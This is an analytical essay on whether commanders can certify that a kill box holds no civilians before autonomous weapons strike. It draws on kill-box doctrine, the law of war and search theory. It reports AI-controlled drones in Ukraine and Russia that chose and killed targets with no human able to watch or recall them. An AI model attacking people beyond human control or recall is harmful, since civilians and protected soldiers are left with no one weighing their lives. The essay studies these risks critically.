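# Can humans certify that a kill box is free of civilians before an autonomous strike?

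## What is being proposed, and what a kill box is

A kill box is an area that a commander marks on a map for a set time, within which forces may use their weapons with less case-by-case coordination than elsewhere. American aircraft have hunted ground targets in such boxes since the Gulf War of 1991, with crews deciding what to attack. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. A proposal from August 2026 would let autonomous weapons operate inside marked areas for a fixed period if a commander first records that no civilians or friendly troops are there. The proposal depends heavily on whether a commander can know that this recorded statement, the certificate, is true.

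### A test near Chasiv Yar

Ukrainian forces may already have tried something close to this, though no certificate has been made public. On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, of a battlefield test around the middle of 2024. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) retold the account. A Ukrainian unit sent ten four-rotor drones to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, according to the news site dev.ua (2026), and then entered "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets by itself. From then on, nobody had a connection to the drones or could see their video. Piloted drones later flew over the area to find out what the ten had hit, which Kokhanovskyy said was "a couple of soldiers,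 one truck".

The account rests on the drone maker, Kokhanovskyy, who told the magazine that he was not at the test and that the mode never went into wider use, according to the Ukrainian site Glavnoe. Kyiv has not confirmed the story, Gerald Mako notes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Officially, Ukraine fields no weapon that picks and attacks targets without a human, and it bans AI from the last stage of an attack. That ban may be softening. Tom's Hardware reports that officials at the same press event spoke of talks with defence companies about relaxing the rules. Ukrainian soldiers in Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) say that humans still make the decision to attack.

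Russia seems to have done the same. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, cites a New York Times report that a drone with an autonomous AI system killed three people in July 2026. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop.

Even if the Ukrainian account is accurate in every detail, it contains very little evidence about who was in the area. The piloted drones came afterwards, and an overhead camera can show bodies and a burnt truck, but not reliably who the dead were or whether a wounded person had crawled into a cellar. The ten attacking drones sent back no video to compare with those pictures. More generally, Mako points out that weapons without a data link may leave neither operator logs nor footage. The ground truth for this test, meaning what was in fact in the area as opposed to what sensors and reports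 indicated, is therefore unavailable and will probably remain so.

The journalist Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, reads the test as permission by area, in which the human allows the machine to attack anything it identifies inside the box instead of deciding whether to attack each person or vehicle. Smith says the choice of place matters because telling a soldier from a medic, or a military truck from a civilian one, is the hardest technical problem for such a weapon. The more safely a commander can assume that everyone moving in an area is hostile, the less the weapon has to make these distinctions.

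### Kill boxes from the 1970s to the present

Permission by area is much older than these drones. According to *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022), planners in South Korea and West Germany drew up a grid of kill boxes in the late 1970s to coordinate attacks by bombers, fighters, attack helicopters and artillery. The boxes came into wartime use in 1991. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) describes how American air forces used them against Iraqi ground forces and mobile targets far ahead of the coalition's own troops. Each box measured 30 minutes of latitude by 30 minutes of longitude, or 30 nautical miles (56 kilometres) from north to south and somewhat less from east to west. At Kuwait's latitude, that is about 2,700 square kilometres, a little more than Luxembourg. Pilots known as killer scouts passed on target information and kept the aircraft in a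 box out of one another's way.

For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US air command in the region split each box into nine "keypads" of ten by ten nautical miles, each still about 300 square kilometres. It could also designate a box "open", which meant that land forces would not fire artillery or rockets above an agreed altitude there, so aircraft could attack without being hit by their own side's shells. "Open" did not mean that the box had been found free of civilians.

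Because every square of the grid was called a kill box, crews began using the boxes to refer to locations in general, and a controller might send an aircraft to a kill box to refuel. After the war, reviewers asked for a separate reference grid with smaller divisions, and for aircraft to be sent to a kill box only to attack something. The first joint manual, published in 2005, adopted most of these ideas and introduced two types of kill box, blue and purple. In a blue kill box, aircraft may attack ground targets without further coordination with the headquarters that set up the box. A purple kill box also allows artillery and other indirect fire from the surface without that coordination, usually with aircraft and shells kept apart by altitude.

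Current American doctrine, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019), keeps the same core. A kill box is a three-dimensional measure covering a piece of ground and the airspace over it. Forces may attack surface targets inside it without further coordination with the commander who established it, and without a controller to direct each attack run. Its restrictions keep other aircraft and manoeuvring ground forces out. The commander's staff publishes the type of box, when it takes effect and how long it lasts. The aim is to reduce coordination while preventing fratricide, or mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces.

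Its counterpart is the no-fire area, where commanders forbid incoming fire and the effects of fire aimed elsewhere. The headquarters that drew the area may approve an exception for a particular mission, and a friendly force attacked by an enemy inside the area may in some circumstances respond. Staffs also keep a no-strike list of protected places, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that civilians may die if planners fail to turn this list into restrictions on the map. A planner who opens a kill box around a friendly patrol's position would put a no-fire area over the patrol. The no-fire area and the no-strike list both depend on somebody knowing that the patrol or protected place is there.

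They also depend on everyone having the same map, and the history of this is less reassuring. The 2005 manual assumed that command software would soon carry the new kind of kill box. It did not, and according to Fillman and DeFore nobody recognised the mistake until 2020. The main air-planning system still used a message format based on 2003 doctrine, which had no code for the new measure, so units in the field improvised. Parts of the 2014 and 2018 manuals described procedures that the digital systems could not execute. A 2021 test produced a standard that worked on the old format, but it confirmed that staffs at every level still had to track each box's status by hand. In the opening phase of a large war, the order that lists such measures may change up to twelve times a day.

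The manual that followed, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), is not open to the public. ALSSA is the office that writes procedures common to the American services. Its director, Colonel Troy McLain, lists a possible merger of the kill box manual into the one on airspace control. The merger would make sense, because the main purpose of a kill box has always been to keep friendly aircraft, shells and troops out of each other's way.

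### What the crew still has to do

Opening a kill box determines which friendly forces may fire and whom they must ask first, but not whether a given truck is a lawful target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state in bold type that a kill box is "not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". They attach the same warning to the free-fire area, the most permissive measure in their doctrine, where any weapon system may fire without further coordination.

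The people who attack therefore keep several duties. They must obtain positive identification, which means establishing to a stated standard that the target is lawful. They must follow the rules of engagement, the orders that set when and against whom a force may fight, and respect the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to nearby civilians and civilian property. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require positive identification and validation even for targets that appear at short notice, when only minutes may pass between finding and attacking them. They note that a single aircrew may carry out every step, including the decision to engage.

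A farmer who drives a tractor into an open kill box depends entirely on the crew for protection, because the commander who opened the box never asserted that it was free of civilians. If an autonomous weapon replaces the crew, two safeguards remain. One is the target profile, a description such as a shape or heat pattern that the weapon matches against its sensor data. The other is whatever the commander knows about who is in the box.

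Leaving bystanders aside, the expected number of civilians attacked is *n* × *q*, where *n* is the average number of civilians the attacker comes across during the period of attack and *q* is the chance that it attacks a civilian it has come across. In an invented example, a crew comes across two civilians on average and wrongly attacks one in a hundred, so the expected number is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, or one civilian attacked in every fifty periods. If a weapon wrongly attacks one in five, *n* has to fall to 0.1 to give the same result, so the area must hold a twentieth as many civilians. If the weapon attacks everyone it finds, which is how Kokhanovskyy described the 2024 drones, *n* has to fall to 0.02. A weapon that discriminates less well therefore needs an area closer to empty of civilians, and the commander has to know more.

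### Carey's proposal

Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, wants to build that knowledge into the command system. He proposed this on 11 August 2026 in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a post on the law of armed conflict blog run by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. The blog publishes its authors' personal views.

Carey calls the rule that a human must approve every lethal attack "effectively dead". Approval requires a working link to the weapon, time to decide, and an operator with attention to spare, and the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Ukraine's drone commander describes a belt about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front in which movement is close to suicidal. A single kill box of 1991 would have covered the belt's whole depth. Inside it, jamming routinely cuts the operator's link, and human involvement often ends when the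 drone locks on to its target, hundreds of metres before impact. Where the link holds, attacks come faster than operators can properly review them. Carey says an operator who approves a machine's suggestions every few seconds is "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature".

Jamming and tempo support the proposal to different degrees. If the link fails after lock-on, a human has already chosen the target and loses only the chance to call off the attack, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon as defined above. Jamming is a reason to let machines select targets only when the link fails before anyone has seen a target, while tempo is a reason when there are more targets than people can examine. Carey accepts that humans can still approve each attack in some cases, for example with drones that trail an optical fibre, which cannot be jammed, but argues that this approval cannot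 be the main safeguard.

The commander's judgement should therefore move to decisions that a human has time to make. The first is the choice of a program, by which Carey means all the instructions a weapon is given before an attack: which classes of target it may engage, by what rules, and with how much autonomy. Captains of warships with the American Aegis air-defence system already work this way, selecting a mode for the expected threat rather than approving every interception. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has suggested that commanders assign weights to a checklist drawn from the law of war, with a log, so that whoever set the weights is responsible.

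A program alone is too blunt for a drone. In one sortie it may cross an inhabited village, then a friendly platoon, then an empty stretch of enemy ground. A program cautious enough for the village wastes most of the weapon's usefulness over the empty stretch, and changing programs in flight takes the very link that jamming has cut. So Carey ties the program to the map, in these steps:

1. Each weapon system receives a certified rating for each program, which expresses how much confidence its users can have that it will carry the program out.
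2. The commander divides the operating area into cells and gives every cell a risk class. A low-risk cell is one "containing no civilians and no friendly forces".
3. The risk class fixes a ceiling on autonomy. In a low-risk cell, a system with a suitable rating may attack a defined class of targets on its own. In a cell with a hospital the ceiling drops, and only a system with a higher rating may choose targets by itself. Any other system needs direct human control.
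4. The commander activates the cell for a window, a fixed period during which the weapons may attack inside it.
5. Staff load the boundaries and times into the weapon before launch. It then changes programs when it crosses a line on the map or when its clock reaches a set time, and needs no message to do so. Navigation without satellites drifts, but by an amount that engineers can estimate, and a system that drifts too far for a given cell may not operate autonomously there.
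6. When the window expires, or the weapon crosses the boundary, it drops into its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation.

Carey presents this as a modest extension of what armies already do with kill boxes, no-fire areas and declared minefields. The form is indeed similar, since the grid, the opening and closing times and the responsible headquarters are all familiar. Step two is new, because a low-risk cell consists of a finding that civilians are absent. The definition of a kill box requires no such finding, because a crew will look at each target. The post describes no method for making the finding. Carey writes that staffs already produce the intelligence such designations would need, expects AI to draft the maps in time, and concedes that getting designations right, and keeping them right as the battle moves, "is the real work".

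### The parts of a certificate

Any certificate for such a cell has five parts: the claim, the standard of certainty, the evidence, the duration and the signer. Carey's scheme would record an author, a risk rating, a timestamp and an expiry for every boundary, which covers the claim, the duration and the signer but not the standard or the evidence. Without those, investigators will struggle to determine whether the cell was correctly classified when the commander drew it, which is the first question Carey wants them to ask.

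A certificate might state that cell 7 will contain no civilians and no friendly forces from 14:00 to 15:00. This claim covers everyone in the cell, seen or unseen, and is mostly a prediction, because the commander signs before the window opens. A commander activates a cell because enemy soldiers are there or will be, so the signer has to claim that every person in it belongs to the enemy's forces. That requires judging who people are as well as counting them. The wording also omits wounded and surrendering enemy soldiers, whom the law of war protects too.

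The standard is the chance of error that the commander accepts. A false clearance is a certificate that is in force while a civilian or a friendly soldier is in the cell. If one certificate in a hundred is a false clearance, a headquarters that activates 200 cells in a week should expect two false clearances.

The certificate should list the evidence behind it, including which sensors covered which parts of the cell, when, and in what weather, and which units or residents reported. Someone could sign the same certificate after a search that found no civilians or after simply receiving no reports of any, but the search is much stronger evidence. The duration has to run from the last observation. If the last drone passed over cell 7 at 13:00 and the certificate covers 14:00 to 15:00, people have two hours to walk in before the window closes, though the form lists only one. The signer should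 have seen the evidence and have the authority to refuse.

A certificate with all five parts filled in is still worthless unless the signer could have found out that it was false. Some search or report must have been likely to give a different result if civilians had been present, and the signer must have received it before signing. An ordinary camera flown above thick cloud shows no people whether the village below is deserted or full, so a certificate based on that flight is no evidence that the village is empty.

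The other requirement is that someone else can check the certificate. The headquarters must keep the images and reports the commander relied on, and there must be some way to learn afterwards who was in the cell. A careful commander who deletes the footage meets only the first requirement. If a commander signs without looking at the evidence but files everything, that commander still meets the second, and an inspector will at least discover that the commander didn't look. Near Chasiv Yar, the unit could have watched its stretch of the front for a day before launch, which would have given it real grounds for a certificate. Anyone checking it would have had that day's footage, if the unit had kept it, but for the attack itself only the pictures from the piloted drones that came later.

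## How certain the law and military policy require a commander to be

Carey's form has no entry for the standard of certainty, so a commander who signs it must take the standard from the law of war or military policy. The law requires checks and judgement that are reasonable in the circumstances. American policy adds phrases such as "near certainty", which the published rules don't define as a percentage. Neither requires an area to be empty of civilians before an attack, so a commander who signs a certificate of absence claims more than an ordinary strike requires.

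### The rules of Additional Protocol I

Most of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Five of its rules bear on certainty:

- Article 57 obliges whoever plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian or a civilian object.
- Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one.
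- Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks that nobody directs at a specific military objective, and attacks with weapons that nobody can aim at one or whose effects nobody can limit as the protocol requires.
- Article 51 also contains the proportionality rule, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
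- Article 57 further requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

A commander must do whatever checking is "feasible", which later treaties define as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A platoon with one drone and twenty minutes therefore has to do less checking than a headquarters with satellites and a week. No article specifies how confident the commander must be after checking.

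The duty to cancel an attack is hard to meet once a weapon has lost its link. Nobody could have recalled the ten drones near Chasiv Yar if a family had walked into view. Carey's window would end such an attack at a set time, but it could not stop the attack early if a family arrived ten minutes after launch. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the law of war, says users should be able to monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. It says a weapon that does not allow this should have to destroy or disable itself once it no longer serves its purpose.

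More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine, China, Britain and France. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Iran have not joined. Customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding, still applies to them, and the ICRC finds that it includes most of the five rules. It may not include the presumption in Article 50 that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. As the ICRC describes it, customary law requires an attacker in doubt to assess whether there are enough indications to justify the attack.

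The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual stated that, under customary law, "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects", according to a commentary in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) series. Another Lieber Institute post explains the Pentagon's reasoning that such a presumption would probably increase the danger to civilians and weaken respect for the law. In July 2023 the Pentagon changed its position, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, called this a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. She added that the law still lets commanders decide quickly, based on a good-faith assessment of what they know.

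The two presumptions still differ in wording. Under the protocol, doubt is enough to protect a man who might be a fighter or a farmer. Under the American manual, information suggesting that he is a fighter can displace the presumption, and the manual does not specify how much doubt may remain.

Whichever version applies, a certificate has to overcome it for everybody in the cell at once. The commander who signs at 13:30 concludes that anyone the weapon meets at 14:40 will be an enemy, although that person may not have arrived yet or been seen by anyone. The ICRC rejects this kind of reasoning for objects, writing that "sweeping or anticipatory classification" of objects as military is not permissible, with a partial exception for things such as tanks and warships that are military by nature. People change status faster than buildings do, so the objection is stronger for them.

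### Why a false certificate can be lawful

Lawyers judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. The test goes back to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who retreated through northern Norway in the autumn of 1944. He expected Soviet troops to pursue him in strength, so he forced the population out and had his men burn the houses. The pursuit he feared did not come. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg found that, in retrospect, the destruction may well have been unnecessary, but acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have judged it necessary from what he knew. It convicted him of other crimes.

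The philosopher Nathan G. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, gives the modern form of this "Rendulic rule". A court may judge people who plan, authorise or carry out an attack only on their own assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the time. A commander who could have learned a fact by looking at the drone footage therefore cannot use honest ignorance of it as a defence.

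Suppose a commander watches cell 7 for six hours with a heat-sensing camera, confirms with the district office that the villagers left a week ago, and signs the certificate. The certificate is false, because an elderly couple who refused to leave are asleep in a cellar. If the weapon kills them as they come out, she has not broken Article 57, provided that no further feasible check would have found them. If another commander signs for cell 8 without checking anything and the cell happens to be empty, the certificate is true, but the commander has failed to do everything feasible to verify the targets.

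Whether a commander complied with the law therefore depends on the search and the reasoning, not on whether the certificate was right about who was there. An investigator who finds the couple's bodies has proved that the clearance was false but still has no evidence of a violation. To find evidence of a violation, the investigator needs the record of what the commander looked at.

Because the test depends on available information, it is stricter for some attackers than for others. Wood compares an infantryman clearing a trench, who can hear a wounded enemy scream, with the pilot of a fast jet, who cannot and whom the law does not expect to. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a commander for omitting a precaution that another available weapon would have made feasible. On that view, a commander cannot avoid responsibility by choosing a weapon that sends back no information.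 If a piloted drone on an optical fibre could have done the job and shown its operator the cellar door, the commander may have been obliged to use it.

### Reasonable certainty

To apply the law, armed forces usually require "reasonable certainty" about what a target is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define positive identification as reasonable certainty that a "functionally and geospatially defined object of attack" is a lawful military target. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* quotes that definition and notes that Israel described its own standard in the same words after the 2014 war in Gaza.

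Just Security treats the required level of certainty as a sliding scale. A commander may need something like the "clear and convincing evidence" of an American civil court, or something closer to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The more time, intelligence and safety the commander has, the higher the level. John Merriam, an American army lawyer, objects to the word "certainty" because it suggests a fixed quantity of evidence. He thinks reasonableness may require near certainty at a high headquarters with ample surveillance, but much less from a soldier who has seconds to decide. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor, would prefer a specific written standard for each type of situation, so that commanders know what to apply.

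A certificate belongs near the demanding end of this scale. Carey gives the decision to commanders because they have time to think, but they are also legally expected to use that time to check. An operator with eight seconds and a poor picture might reasonably attack on evidence that would not justify an attack by a commander who had all morning. Giving the decision to someone with more time therefore raises the standard it has to meet, at least where that person also has good enough sensors.

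### Near certainty and its exceptions

The "near certainty" standard comes from counterterrorism policy. The Obama administration's 2013 *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force* covered lethal strikes outside the United States and outside "areas of active hostilities". It required near certainty that the terrorist target was present and near certainty "that non-combatants will not be injured or killed". According to a footnote, men of military age near a target may be non-combatants. The fuller White House guidance that the document summarizes allowed departures in extraordinary circumstances.

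The first Trump administration replaced these rules in 2017. The White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) still requires near certainty that non-combatants will not be harmed, and requires agencies to use "all reasonably available information and means of verification", but it lets them propose variations. Middle East Eye reports that officials later told the New York Times the administration had often made exceptions. According to Common Dreams (2021), these exceptions kept the near certainty standard for women and children but required only reasonable certainty for adult civilian men. The Biden administration suspended the rules and wrote its own in October 2022. According to Kokotakis (2023), the new rules again required near certainty that no civilian would be harmed, and also required the president's permission for strikes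 on suspected militants outside conventional war zones.

Near certainty is the published standard closest to a certificate that no civilians are present, but it covers only harm from one strike at a known place. A commander can meet that standard when a family is 500 metres from a small missile's target, because the missile will not reach them. If the family were inside an active cell, the certificate would be false, and the weapon could fly to them.

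### Collateral damage estimates

American staff estimate collateral damage by drawing a circle around the aim point to show how far the chosen weapon's blast and fragments would reach, then listing the buildings inside it. If changing the weapon, fuse or angle cannot keep civilian buildings out of the circle, they estimate how many people are in those buildings from the type of building and the time of day. The result determines who may approve the strike. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved all of them.

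The method is hard to apply to a cell because it needs an aim point, and an autonomous weapon picks its own after launch. The staff would have to repeat the estimate for every spot where the weapon might attack. The method also leaves out passers-by whose presence planners cannot predict, such as people walking or driving through. Those are the people most likely to turn up in a cell that was empty an hour ago. A low estimate means that few civilians live or work near the target but does not establish that none are there.

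### The standards in force in 2026

According to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), President Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum on 30 January 2025 and brought back the 2017 rules. Near certainty is therefore American policy again, with variations allowed, but only for counterterrorism strikes and raids. In a kill box on a front line between two armies, American commanders would instead follow the law of war, the standard of reasonable certainty for positive identification, and the operation's rules of engagement, which are usually secret.

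The Pentagon also has a general policy on civilian harm, a December 2023 instruction that federal law requires it to maintain. The instruction is still in force, but much of the staff meant to carry it out is gone. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found in May that the department "may not comply" with the instruction. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven of the eleven objectives in its action plan. Officials then proposed major changes, and commands stopped work even though the secretary had announced no decision by April 2026. The department stopped funding the civilian harm database weeks or months before its planned start, and one regional or functional command had largely disbanded its specialists by March 2025. The under secretary for policy declined to draw up a plan for complying with the statute.

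Defence secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "stupid rules of engagement" at a news conference on 2 March 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), he had by then replaced the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force and abolished the "civilian environment teams". According to Rose and Allam's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), the military has killed hundreds of non-combatants since it gutted the civilian-protection programme, and the reaction may bring part of it back. The loss of specialists matters more for certificates than any change in the wording of the rules, because a commander who wants to know whether people still live in cell 7 would have asked staff like these.

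### Could the standard be a number?

A certificate could state a probability, for example that the commander is 99 per cent sure the cell holds no civilians. That probability would have to apply to the whole cell, because a commander can be less sure of a group than of each person in it. If a commander watches twenty people and is 99 per cent sure that each is a fighter, and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are fighters is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, so almost one such group in five would include at least one civilian. To be 99 per cent sure of the whole group, the commander would have to be about 99.95 per cent sure of each person.

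A probability also leaves out how many people are at risk. A one per cent chance that the weapon kills a lone farmer means 0.01 expected deaths, while a one per cent chance that it attacks a crowded shelter and kills 200 people means 2. Under the proportionality rule, a commander must treat these cases differently and weigh the expected harm in each against the military advantage, so no single percentage can replace the rule.

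Commanders who apply the rule attack by attack can miss how small expected tolls add up across cells. Suppose again that a headquarters has two false clearances among its 200 cells in a week, and that each kills three civilians. The expected toll is then 0.03 deaths per cell, which a commander could defend for almost any target worth attacking, but six deaths over the week.

Merriam's objection to fixed quantities is a good reason to keep a percentage out of the law, since the same figure would be too lax for a headquarters and impossible for a platoon to meet, but it is a weaker objection to using one in military policy. Forces could set a percentage for certificates alone, as Corn's approach suggests, and vary it with the number of people who might be in the cell. Commanders' estimates would often be inaccurate at first. But reviewers could check a standard of "99 per cent" against the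 outcomes of a hundred past certificates, which they could not usefully do with "reasonable certainty" because almost any record could fit that description.

### Why the law does not require an empty area

The law permits some attacks that the attacker expects to kill civilians. A commander may bomb an ammunition train knowing that two railway workers will probably die, if two deaths are not excessive compared with the expected military advantage and no feasible alternative would kill fewer. Somebody has to weigh the deaths against the advantage for that target at that time.

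An autonomous weapon cannot weigh the expected loss of civilian life against the military gain, and the commander can do so only roughly, because nobody knows at launch what the weapon will attack, or where. Certifying that the cell holds no civilians replaces this value judgement with a factual claim. If the claim is true, the expected loss of civilian life inside the cell is zero, so there is nothing to weigh against the military gain, and the weapon has no civilian to mistake for a soldier. If the claim is false and a shepherd is in the cell, nobody has weighed his life against the military gain, and whether the weapon attacks him depends on its target profile.

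Two American military lawyers, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, argued in 2013 that even a weapon wholly unable to tell civilians from soldiers can be lawful where there are no civilians, for example against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping lanes. Anyone can check on a map that these places are remote, but it is harder to confirm that no civilians remain in a village that people left last week.

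Wood argues that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard no weapon meets. Rifles and bombs cannot tell civilians from soldiers, and the law has never required them to, because its duties fall on the people who use them. Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside and important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone and would break the law by choosing the bomb, since the drone kills fewer civilians.

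The ICRC reads the same rules more strictly. It says users must make sure, before activation, that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, across the whole area and period, whoever or whatever triggers them. It regards activating a weapon against troop carriers as an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to set it off. Wood discusses nearly the same case, an anti-tank weapon that might hit construction machinery, and thinks it can be lawful if destroying the tanks matters enough and no more discriminating weapon is available.

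The disagreement is about how to classify a civilian whom the weapon selects by mistake. If the cleaner with the mop is an incidental casualty, like someone standing near a bomb, the proportionality rule applies and some such deaths are lawful. If the weapon has made her the object of attack, the case falls under the rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and no military gain can excuse the attack. Wood argues that a weapon only executes a process, so the attack is the human's, and the human directed it at the command centre.

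This works well for the command centre, because a human has already identified the building as military. In one of Carey's cells, the commander has picked a piece of ground and a class of targets. The objective may be any man with a rifle in several square kilometres, so it is much less clear that the attack is "directed at a specific military objective", as Article 51 requires. Wood accepts that a weapon without limits of time and place could be a grave danger, and that much depends on whether the attacker expects civilians to be present. But for Wood their presence is one consideration among several, and a very valuable target could outweigh a known risk to them. The ICRC wants a new treaty to make the absence of civilians a condition of use. On either view, a commander needs good evidence about who is in the cell.

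### The people a certificate leaves out

A cell with no civilians or friendly forces in it can still contain people whom nobody may attack. Army medics and chaplains belong to the enemy's forces but are protected. So are soldiers who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. Article 41 of the protocol covers captured soldiers, those who clearly express an intention to surrender, and those who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The article protects anyone who "should be recognized" as *hors de combat*, so failing to notice does not automatically excuse an attacker.

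Wood thinks machines can handle much of this. A surrendering soldier must make the intention clear, usually by laying down arms and raising both hands, and Wood reports that some autonomous systems can already recognise such patterns. A wounded soldier who keeps fighting remains a lawful target. Wood also argues that a drone's poor view does not by itself make its use illegal, because the law does not expect a pilot to notice every wounded man on the ground.

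The ICRC doubts that a target profile can capture enough context. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada take it as a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. A wounded man may lie still, crawl towards the enemy for help, or wave incoherently in pain. The ICRC adds that sending swarms of anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury may amount to denying quarter, the crime of fighting so that nobody survives.

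Adding these groups to the form would not solve the problem. Before signing, a commander could in principle look for a field hospital and find out whether medics work in the cell. But nobody can certify that no soldier will be wounded or try to surrender during the window, because the attack itself wounds soldiers and prompts surrenders. If the first of ten drones wounds a soldier and the second finds him a minute later, he became protected after the commander signed and before anyone could reconsider. Restricting the target profile to tanks and guns would spare most wounded soldiers lying in the open, but not a crew trying to surrender from inside their vehicle.

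## Inferring that an area is empty from seeing no one

Whatever standard of certainty a commander has to meet, the main evidence for a certificate will usually be a search that found nobody. This is weaker evidence than a search that finds someone, because one clear picture of a child proves that the cell holds a civilian, while a picture of an empty courtyard proves only that nobody was standing there when it was taken. To observe that the whole cell is empty, someone would have to simultaneously see every place where a person could be, which is nearly possible on a salt flat but impossible in a village, where roofs hide people.

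The commander therefore has to infer that the cell is empty. The inference depends on how likely it was, before the search, that people were in the cell, and on the detection probability, which is the chance that the search would have noticed them if they were there. The detection probability is zero for a camera above thick cloud.

### The search formula and Bayes' rule

The mathematics comes from submarine hunting. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) traces it to a research group in the US Navy that wanted an efficient way to find enemy submarines in the Second World War. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician in that group, published the basic results from 1946 onwards. Rescue services use the theory too, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) is a simplified explanation of it. Koopman's formula for a random search gives the detection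 probability *d* as

*d* = 1 − exp(−*wvt*/*A*)

Here *w* is the width of the strip in which the searcher effectively finds people, *v* is the searcher's speed, *t* is the time spent searching and *A* is the size of the area. In a very short time Δ*t*, the searcher sweeps a patch of size *wv*Δ*t*. If the track is random, the chance of finding a given person in that patch is its share of the area, *wv*Δ*t*/*A*, and the chance of missing them is one minus that. Koopman assumed that each short stretch of searching is independent of the ones before it, so the chances of missing multiply. As the stretches get shorter, their product approaches exp(−*wvt*/*A*), and *d* is one minus that. A random track crosses some ground twice and some not at all, so a searcher who has swept a total area equal to *A* has a *d* of only 63 per cent, lower than if they had flown in parallel strips.

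Take an invented cell of one square kilometre with a 20 per cent chance of holding civilians before anyone searches it. A drone with a sweep width of 200 metres searches at 15 metres per second for ten minutes. It sweeps 1.8 square kilometres in all, so *d* is 1 − exp(−1.8), or about 0.83. Suppose it finds nobody. Bayes' rule, which shows how to revise a probability after new evidence, gives the chance that civilians are there anyway:

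*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the chance before the search. This version assumes that the search never reports a person who isn't there. The result is about 4 per cent, which is easier to follow with a thousand such cells. Civilians are in 200 of them, and the drone finds them in 167 and misses them in 33. It also finds nobody in the 800 empty cells. A commander who certifies every cell where the drone found nobody signs 833 certificates, and 33 of them are false.

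The calculation so far assumes that the drone could have found anyone in the cell. Suppose instead that each occupied cell holds one family that stays together, and that a third of these families are in cellars, where the camera cannot detect them. The drone then misses 89 families out of 200, and the chance that a certified cell is occupied rises to 10 per cent. The table shows what happens if the drone keeps searching and still finds nobody.

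| Minutes of search | Chance of civilians if none are in cellars | Chance of civilians if a third of families are in cellars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 7.8% |
| 60 | under 0.001% | 7.7% |

However long the search lasts, the figure in the right-hand column never falls below about 7.7 per cent. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* proves that under the best search plan, the true chance of finding a stationary target approaches certainty as the search time grows without limit. No such result can hold for a target that the sensor cannot detect. A commander knows only the subjective detection probability, which is calculated from assumptions about where people are likely to be. A commander who has forgotten about the cellars will calculate 0.1 per cent after half an hour, when the correct figure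 is 7.8 per cent.

The answer also depends heavily on the 20 per cent chance, assumed before the search, that the cell is occupied. After the same ten-minute search, assuming nobody is in a cellar, a starting chance of 50 per cent falls only to 14 per cent, and one of 2 per cent falls to 0.3 per cent. Commanders have to get the starting figure from a source other than the search, such as reports of an evacuation.

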